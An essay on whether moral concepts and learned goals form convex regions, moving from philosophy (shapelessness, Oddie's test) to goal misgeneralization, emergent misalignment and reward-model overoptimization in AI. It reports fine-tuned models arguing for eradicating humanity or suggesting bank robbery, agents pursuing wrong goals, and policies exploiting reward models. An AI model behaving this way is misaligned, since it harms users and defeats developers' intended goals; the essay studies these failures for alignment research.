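### The shapelessness thesis

Some philosophers doubt that fair acts, or cruel or generous ones, have anything in common that can be described without moral terms. Two acts can differ morally only if they also differ in some other way, such as how many people they hurt. In 1981, John McDowell argued that even so, the acts a moral term applies to might not form a group in non-moral terms. Someone who had seen a long list of cruel acts, each described neutrally, might be unable to recognize the next one without already understanding what cruelty is. Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* defines the shapelessness thesis as the claim that no non-evaluative similarity unifies the things an evaluative term applies to.

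If this is true, moral concepts are not convex in any space with purely non-evaluative dimensions, because a convex region there would be such a unifying similarity. But they could be convex in a space of moral similarity. The survey at Texas A&M used a space of this kind, since students were told to disregard accidental factual similarities and compare the cases morally, so its results are compatible with McDowell's view. The wording of the fairness principle even fits that view, because the principle forbids "unfair inequalities", and someone who doesn't yet know what is unfair can't apply it.

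Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, reject shapelessness. They argue that a predicate applies to things because of how those things are, so there should be a pattern in the things it applies to. They also describe how new information can reverse a moral judgment more than once. Breaking a promise seems wrong until we learn that it saved a life, and wrong again when we learn that many more people died as a result.

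Such reversals are compatible with convexity. Let x be the number of lives saved by breaking the promise and y the number lost. The three stages could be (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 5), which we judge wrong, right and wrong. If breaking the promise is wrong unless it saves more lives than it costs, the wrong acts are those with y ≥ x, which form a convex half-plane. The judgment changes twice because the new information moves the act out of this half-plane and then back into it.

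Tsu, in *Shapelessness and predication*, replies that the argument from predication gives no compelling reason to reject shapelessness. The case for shapelessness is weak too. Väyrynen finds no direct argument for it in the literature, and points out that McDowell argued only that it could be true. Väyrynen adds that if moral terms are shapeless, many other terms probably are as well. For example, the things that count as pain may share no similarity that can be described in non-psychological terms. Shapelessness would then be a general difficulty in describing one kind of thing in the vocabulary of another, and moral concepts would not be a special exception to Gärdenfors's thesis.

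Concepts such as "cruel" and "tactful" both describe and evaluate. Some philosophers hold that one can't split them into a neutral description and a separate judgment of approval or disapproval. In *Shapelessness and the Thick*, Roberts (2011) argues that anyone who holds this must also accept shapelessness, the view that no pattern of neutral features unites the things such a concept applies to. On this view, no region in a space of neutral features, convex or not, could define cruelty.

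### Oddie's convexity test

The philosopher Graham Oddie uses convexity to defend the reality of moral properties. Blumson (2019), in *Naturalness and Convex Class Nominalism*, reports that Oddie adopts Gärdenfors's convexity criterion for natural properties. Chappell (2007), in a review of Oddie's book *Value, Reality and Desire*, explains that on Oddie's view a moral concept corresponds to a real property only if it is convex. For example, justice is a real property only if punishments between two just punishments are also just.

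The test bears on Frank Jackson's argument that moral properties are natural ones. As Suikkanen explains it in *Non-Naturalism*, one could in principle write a complete non-moral description of every possible right act and join the descriptions with "or". The resulting predicate would apply to all right acts and no others. Jackson holds that properties which necessarily occur together are identical, so rightness would be the natural property that the predicate describes.

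Suikkanen cites Oddie's reply that such a list might pick out a moral property rather than a natural one. Convexity would support this reply if the right acts were scattered across a space of natural features but formed a single convex region in a space of value, much as a class that isn't convex in one layer of a network can become convex in the next. But the reply works only if Oddie can describe the space of value without first deciding which acts are right.

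A moral concept can also be convex when its opposite is not. Suppose two people have contributed equally to a project and share a bonus. Giving the first person 10% is unfair, and so is giving her 90%, but halfway between them is an equal split, which is fair. "Unfair" is therefore not convex, whereas "fair" is, because it covers a single range around 50%. By Oddie's test, fairness in this example would be a real property, and unfairness would be only the lack of that property.

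Chappell objects that the test is too permissive, because for almost any concept one can find two similar instances with only other instances between them. This objection works only if one such pair is enough to pass the test. The definition of convexity requires the condition to hold for every pair, so "unfair" isn't convex just because every split between 10% and 15% is unfair. Splits of 10% and 90% are also unfair, and there are fair splits between them. Chappell also objects that there are too many possible lines of similarity between cases. This is harder to answer, and is again the problem of choosing the space. Chappell suggests that the test might measure the degree to which something is a property, which is close to how researchers use convexity scores for neural networks.

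### A compromise between two just sentences

Some moral concepts do not seem to be convex. Suppose that the right sentence for a certain crime is 12 years, and that courts should convict only if the evidence makes guilt at least 95% likely. Then it is just to impose 12 years when guilt is 99% likely, and to acquit when guilt is 1% likely. But the midpoint between these outcomes, a six-year sentence when guilt is 50% likely, is unjust because the evidence is too weak to convict.

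In a plane with the probability of guilt on one axis and the length of the prison sentence on the other, the just outcomes form two line segments. One is at 0 years for probabilities below 95%, and the other is at 12 years for probabilities of 95% or more. The region is not connected, so it also fails the weaker requirement of star-shapedness.

The result depends on what the first axis represents. If it is the defendant's degree of responsibility, and just sentences are proportional to it, someone with half of full responsibility should get six years. The just outcomes then lie on a straight line from no responsibility and no punishment to full responsibility and 12 years, and a straight line is convex. The midpoint is a six-year sentence in both examples, but it is just only in this one.

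A defender of the criterion could use as a dimension the gap between the sentence a court imposes and the one it should impose. "Just" would then cover the points near zero, which form a convex region in both examples. But nobody can calculate the gap without already knowing which sentence is just. The defender could also split "just" into two convex concepts, "justly convicted" and "justly acquitted", but "just" is an ordinary word that covers both, so it would remain a counterexample.

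The example doesn't support shapelessness either. The region has a simple description in terms of probabilities and years, and someone who knew the rule could apply it to new trials. The example illustrates holism, the view that a consideration can count in favour of something in one context and against it in another. A longer sentence can make an outcome more just when guilt is nearly certain and less just when it is in doubt. Oddie has constructed a model in which value is radically holistic and shows that extreme shapelessness follows. The holism in the two trials is milder, and it makes the region non-convex without making justice shapeless.

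Gärdenfors could still object that the plane is the wrong space, because people might not place the compromise between the two just outcomes. Researchers would have to ask people how similar the three trials are, but people may call the compromise dissimilar because they consider it unjust. Verheyen and Peterson's data suggest that this is a real risk. A map they built only from the principles students had chosen closely resembled the map built from similarity ratings, even for students who gave their ratings before seeing the principles. Changing the order of the questions may therefore not be enough to keep moral verdicts out of the space.

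### Moral concepts in language models

Nobody seems to have measured whether language models represent moral concepts as convex regions. Published convexity scores for neural networks cover classes such as animals, spoken digits and newsgroup topics. A linear probe that distinguishes descriptions of fair acts from descriptions of unfair ones would not answer the question, because both of its decision regions are always convex.

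Series of trials like those above would make a better test. Researchers could write many versions that gradually change the evidence and the sentence, ask people which outcomes are just, and record a model's activation vectors for the same texts. They could then check whether the vectors for outcomes that people reject lie between the vectors for outcomes that people accept. A second series that varies responsibility instead of the evidence would serve as a control. If the vector for the six-year sentence lay between the other two in both series, the model's representation would reflect the numbers in the text but not the moral difference between the two series.

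## From a convex concept to a goal that generalizes

Suppose developers train an AI model to keep people healthy, using examples of healthy and unhealthy patients. If "healthy" is a convex region of the model's representation space, every patient between two healthy ones also counts as healthy. The model might then pursue the right goal for patients it has never seen. This would be a reason to worry less about goal misgeneralization, in which a model competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that matched the intended one only during training. The argument needs five premises:

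1. The intended goal is a natural concept.
2. The model represents this concept as a convex region.
3. Training attaches the model's behaviour to this concept and not to another one that fits the same examples.
4. New situations lie between those in the training data.
5. Pursuing the goal does not drive the model to the edge of the region or beyond it.

### Whether AI systems learn human concepts

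Parts of this argument predate the measurements of convexity in neural networks. In the abstract of a 2015 paper on concept learning, posted as *My new paper*, Kaj Sotala writes that an autonomous AI may have to act on concepts that nobody can define rigorously, such as well-being or rights. He reviews evidence that the human brain forms its concepts with a fairly small set of rules and mechanisms. If so, developers might be able to build AI systems that use similar ones to learn similar concepts. One complication he mentions is that human thought depends on having a body.

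Sotala (2015) adds in *Concept Safety* that a given task may have one best way to organize its data, which people and AI systems would both find even if they work differently. He acknowledged in the comments that this holds only if the same organization is best for both brain cells and computers, and the brain has come close to it. He expected the brain to fall short in evolutionarily recent tasks, such as abstract mathematics. The same could be true of moral questions that our ancestors never faced, such as how to treat millions of strangers fairly.

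John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is more general. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* explains that the information about a system that matters far away from it usually has far fewer dimensions than the system itself. For example, someone across the room from a kettle may need to know the water's temperature but not the position of every molecule. According to the hypothesis, these low-dimensional summaries are the concepts people use, and a wide variety of minds and machines will learn roughly the same ones. If so, alignment would be much simpler, because developers could rely on a model to have the concepts they want it to act on.

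The hypothesis could help Gärdenfors choose the space, because it predicts which dimensions different learners will share. But it doesn't predict the shape of the regions. For example, the region "below 10 or above 90 degrees" is not convex, even though temperature may be a natural dimension.

A reader who commented on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* thinks the strong form of the hypothesis is mostly false, because languages, cultures and academic fields develop different abstractions even though people have nearly identical brains. *Natural Abstractions* formalizes several of Wentworth's proofs but also criticizes the programme's progress, methods and relevance to alignment.

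Colour words show how the reader and Wentworth could both be partly right. People with normal colour vision perceive similar dimensions of colour, and the colour words of most languages name regions that are close to convex, but the boundaries differ between languages. An AI model could similarly share our dimensions and have a convex concept of health, but with its boundary in the wrong place. Wentworth is more confident that the things people care about are natural abstractions than that human values themselves are.

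Fine-tuning made classes such as animals and spoken digits more convex, but nobody seems to have made such measurements for moral concepts.

### Two goals that fit the same training

In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left end of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play it by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. Only the coin earned a reward, and during training it was always at the right end. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agents usually ignored it and ran to the right end. They still avoided the obstacles, so they had kept their abilities but pursued the wrong goal.

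A follow-up study, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that such an agent collected the coin in 59.13% of levels with random coin positions, only slightly more than a baseline agent's 55.50%. The trained agent did not look for the coin and often touched it only because it was in the way.

A toy model shows why convexity would not have helped. Let a be the agent's position and c the coin's, both measured from 0 at the left end to 1 at the right end. Each situation is then a point (c, a) in a square.

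| Goal | Condition | Shape in the square | Successful positions if c = 1 | Successful positions if c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be at the coin | \|a − c\| ≤ 0.05 | Diagonal strip | 0.95 to 1 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| Be at the right end | a ≥ 0.95 | Band along the top | 0.95 to 1 | 0.95 to 1 |

Both regions are convex. During training c is always 1, so the two goals agree on every position and earn the same reward. They differ only when the coin moves. Infinitely many other convex goals lie between these two, such as being within 0.05 of the point halfway between the coin and the right end. Convexity therefore doesn't determine which goal an agent will learn.

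Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn whichever goal is easier, for example because it depends on simpler features or brings more frequent rewards. In another experiment, they trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent chose the gem 89% of the time. "Yellow" and "line" are both natural concepts, so a concept's naturalness doesn't determine which goal the agent learns either.

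*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives an example without a neural network. An assistant learns to book flights by watching Alice choose twice, and both times she takes the only non-stop flight. The assistant models her preferences as a weighted sum of price, stops and night flights. Alice's true weights are −1, −5 and −3, but weights of 1, −5 and 2 fit her choices equally well. With these weights, the assistant prefers expensive night flights, so it next books the worst available flight.

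The weights that fit Alice's choices form a convex set, because each flight she rejected adds one linear inequality. The average of the two sets of weights above (0, −5 and −0.5) therefore also fits, and it describes a customer who doesn't care about the price. Convexity guarantees that all the other weights between the right ones and the wrong ones fit too, and many of those are also wrong.

It may not even be clear which region to measure. The CoinRun agents had two parts, an actor that chose moves and a critic that estimated future reward. The critic's estimates were high near the wall at the right end, whether or not a coin was visible. But when the researchers made this wall permeable, the actor ran through it all 114 times it got that far, leaving the place where the critic's estimates were highest. Shah and colleagues define a goal by what a model's behaviour achieves, and do not require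 the model to represent the goal internally. Under that definition, a model can have a goal without having a region for it that researchers could test for convexity.

### When training selects a broader concept

Research on emergent misalignment shows that language models can also learn a different concept from the one in their training examples. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, and the model then also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming and argued for eradicating humanity (recounted in Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026). In OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a model fine-tuned on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly.

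"Writing insecure code" and "behaving maliciously" both fit Betley's training examples, and the first concept lies inside the second. Both could be convex, so convexity can't explain why the model learned the broader one.

One explanation is that the broad concept is easier to learn. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) cites a study by Anna Soligo and colleagues that supports this with measures of efficiency and stability. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, who wrote the 2026 paper, also looked for a narrower solution by fine-tuning a model on risky financial advice with various schedules for the learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the network. If a narrow solution were easy to find, some run should have learned the bad advice at least as well as another while behaving clearly better elsewhere. They found no such run. This is only modest evidence, because they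 tried one combination of model and data and varied only the schedule.

OpenAI's explanation is that the models adopt a misaligned persona. Its researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find directions in GPT-4o's representation space that became more active after the harmful fine-tuning. The most influential direction was also active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters, such as war criminals. Adding this direction to the original model's activations produced harmful answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activations made such answers less frequent.

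This fits Gärdenfors's idea that natural concepts are easy to learn. Texts contain many malicious characters but probably few who are malicious only when they write code. Here, though, the easily learned concept was the wrong one. Good behaviour also generalized easily. Training on 120 examples of secure code brought the misaligned model's rate of harmful answers back to 0%. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of OpenAI's study, reports that a few hundred harmless examples are enough.

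Such recoveries may be less robust than they seem. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that differences in answer length largely explained why a few good examples also appeared to remove misalignment almost at once in its experiments. When the answers were similar in length, the models could repeatedly become misaligned and recover.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject a general evil persona. They compared the directions associated with misalignment in models trained on different data. Bad medical and bad financial advice produced similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.77, but bad medical advice and insecure code produced almost perpendicular ones (−0.04). In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing its own direction reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised it to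 15.28%.

Format also affected the rate of misalignment, which fell by 52.5% on average when Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code or code as advice without changing the content. Developers may think of a training set as examples of one concept, "bad advice", while the model also treats the format as relevant.

There is also evidence for shared mechanisms. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranks attention heads by their connection to misalignment and finds that three of the top five are in the same places in every fine-tuned model it examines. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' results, because the same heads could write different directions.

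Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on 13 harmful datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and discrimination. Fine-tuning on good answers to the same prompts caused almost no misbehaviour, so the harmful answers were responsible. Two models with almost the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways, so "misaligned" may not be a single concept in these models. Domingues and colleagues consider it an open question why the models generalize so broadly.

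None of these studies measured convexity, and finding a persona direction doesn't test it, because any direction with a threshold gives a convex region. A test would have to check whether activations for ordinary behaviour lie between those for several kinds of misbehaviour.

### Situations unlike the training data

New inputs almost never lie between known ones in a space with many dimensions, and in image classifiers, closeness to known inputs mattered more. Li and colleagues found that closeness also mattered in emergent misalignment. They took 822 user prompts that a model could answer harmfully and measured how far each was from the average training prompt in the original model's representation space. After fine-tuning, the models gave more harmful answers to closer prompts. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data,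 compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. They averaged the scores of prompts at similar distances and chose the layer with the best result, so the relation for a single prompt is probably weaker.

Li and colleagues' measure of distance depends only on the angle between two activation vectors. All vectors within a fixed angle of the average form a convex cone if that angle is less than 90°. If harmfulness depended only on this distance, the prompts that draw harmful answers would form a convex region, but this would be a consequence of the measure rather than a finding about concepts. If good behaviour also fades with distance, a model trained to be helpful could lose its goal gradually, without crossing a clear boundary. They studied only harmful training, so this remains to be tested.

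Some goals do carry over to situations outside the range of the examples. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten examples of how to evaluate expressions such as x + y − 3, in which it had to ask the user for the values of exactly two unknowns before answering. It then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when there were none, as in 6 + 2, it still asked a question such as "What's 6?" Convexity predicts neither the successes nor the failure, because every example had two unknowns and none of these cases lies between them.

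An agent can also create new situations by succeeding. In a game that Shah and colleagues designed, the agent earns points for apples and loses points when monsters catch it. Shields protect it and destroy the monsters that run into them. One agent trained in rounds of 25 steps, when monsters were almost always around, so it was right to collect many shields. In rounds of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields it no longer needed. Agents trained in rounds of 100 steps stopped collecting shields once the monsters were gone, because they had experienced a world without monsters during training.

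In another game, the agent earns points by cutting down trees, which grow back more slowly the fewer there are. As it became better at cutting, it usually destroyed the whole forest and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned restraint. While the agent was still clumsy, the goals "cut trees sustainably" and "cut trees as fast as possible" led to the same behaviour. They required different behaviour only because the agent had become competent. If a model changes what situations it encounters, developers can't assume that new situations will lie between old ones.

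### Seeking the best instance of a concept

A classifier only has to decide whether a point is inside a region, but a model that pursues a goal searches for the highest-scoring point it can reach, so the way scores vary within the region also matters.

Suppose a heating system learns "comfortably warm" from rooms at 19 to 23 degrees, with rooms below 18 degrees as counterexamples. It could use the temperature itself as a score and count everything from 18 degrees upwards as warm. Or it could score rooms by their closeness to a prototype at 21 degrees,

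score = −(temperature − 21)²,

and count those with a score of at least −9, which are the rooms from 18 to 24 degrees. Both rules classify all the examples correctly, and both regions are convex. But the linear score has no maximum, so a system that tries to raise it will heat the room as much as it can. The prototype score is highest at 21 degrees, and a system that maximizes it will stop there.

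Even in a bounded region, a linear score reaches its maximum at the edge, unless it is constant. In the CoinRun agent, for example, the actor kept moving right even after passing the wall, as if farther right were always better, whereas the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall.

The same problem arises when developers train language models with a reward model, a network that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. A typical reward model ends in a linear layer that turns the last activation vector into a single score. The vectors that score above any given threshold therefore form a half-space. In this sense, "good answer" is convex, but a language model can still learn to produce bad answers that score highly.

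In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of human raters and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its ratings, then either selected the answers that the smaller models scored highest or trained a language model to produce high-scoring answers. As they optimized further, the large model's score first rose and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

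In one of their methods, a language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the best. The true score then follows approximately

true score = d · (α − β · d),

where α and β are constants fitted to the data and d measures how far the selection has moved from the language model's usual answers. More precisely, d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is log n − (n − 1)/n for this method. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the true score peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 148 answers. At d = 4, or about 24 million answers, it is back to 0.

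Scoring answers by their closeness to a prototype would remove the reward for going to extremes in the representation space, but it could still fail in other ways. A strange input might, like an adversarial example, produce an activation vector very close to the prototype. The prototype could also be too modest a goal. A medical model scored on closeness to the typical healthy patient would get no reward for doing better than that.

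Another option is to treat every point in the region as equally good. If any temperature from 18 to 24 degrees is fine and the heating can be off by one degree, the system can aim for anything from 19 to 23 degrees to allow for that uncertainty. But this prevents extreme temperatures only if the region also has an upper limit, which convexity doesn't guarantee. The region from 18 degrees upwards is also convex, and a system that used it could heat the room to 60 degrees and count that as equally good.

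### How convexity could narrow the choice of goals

Defenders of the argument could concede that convexity doesn't single out the intended goal but still claim that it rules out many others. Training would then need fewer examples to eliminate the remaining unintended goals.

The model of CoinRun supports this once the training levels vary. Suppose the coin is at 1 in some levels and at 0.8 in others. The agent has learned that success means a position from 0.95 to 1 in the former and from 0.75 to 0.85 in the latter. Without any restriction on the goal's shape, it could still run to the right end in all other levels. To see what convexity adds, suppose that position a counts as success when the coin is at 0.5, and let b be any successful position when the coin is at 1. On the line between (0.5, a) and (1, b), the point where the coin is at 0.8 has the agent at

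0.4a + 0.6b.

If the goal is convex, this position must also be a success, so it has to be between 0.75 and 0.85. This requires a to be at least 0.45 when b = 0.95, and at most 0.625 when b = 1. An agent with a convex goal would therefore stop at the coin or slightly to the right of it, and could not prefer the right end.

Convexity restricts the goal even when the coin is at 0.5, outside the training range of 0.8 to 1, because the agent also knows which positions did not count as success. This conclusion assumes that some position counts as success when the coin is at 0.5, and that the agent represents the two positions in a space like this one.

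The experiments with real agents only partly fit this picture. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved how the agents' goal generalized. In Shah and colleagues' version, agents that had seen coins only in the rightmost 20% of the level went for coins anywhere. But convexity may not be the reason. Once running to the right end no longer always works, following the coin may be the easiest goal that still works.

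A maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues counts against the hopeful view. They trained agents to find a piece of cheese that was always in or near the upper right corner. Even when the cheese's position varied, the agents kept using the corner as a guide until the area where the cheese could appear was quite large. If the agents had represented the goal as a convex region of mouse and cheese positions, much less variation should have been enough to stop them relying on the corner.

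### An experiment on convex goals

Researchers could test the claim directly by varying the shape of the intended goal. Agents would play a game like CoinRun in which each level contains several coloured discs, and only certain colours earn a reward. For one group, the rewarded colours would form a convex set in CIELAB, the colour space used for the World Color Survey. For a second group, they would form a star-shaped set with a smooth edge, and for a third, they would be scattered across the space. All three sets would contain the same number of colours.

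During training, the rewarded disc would be at the right end in almost every level. The researchers would vary the share of exceptions, for example 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 5%, and train at least 20 agents for each combination. They would then place the discs at random and record how often each agent went to a rewarded disc instead of the right end. Some test colours would be new, including some between the rewarded colours and some beyond them.

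With no exceptions, all the agents should run to the right end, whatever the shape of the rewarded set, because they would not need the colours. If convexity narrows the choice of goals, the agents with the convex set should need fewer exceptions than the others to learn the intended goal. If the agents with the star-shaped set need equally few, a smooth boundary is enough. If the agents with the scattered colours also need no more, the shape of the rewarded set does not affect which goal the agents learn, at least in this game.

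A set that is convex in human colour space may not be convex in the network's representation space. The researchers should therefore start all agents from networks already trained to recognize colours, and calculate the graph convexity score of each rewarded set before the agents play. They could then check whether this score predicts which agents learn the intended goal, and whether it still does after accounting for two simpler measurements: the accuracy of a linear probe for the rewarded colours, and the share of each colour's nearest neighbours that are also rewarded. If the score is predictive only before accounting for these measurements, convexity would still be a sign that a goal is easy to learn, but developers could find that out more easily with a probe.
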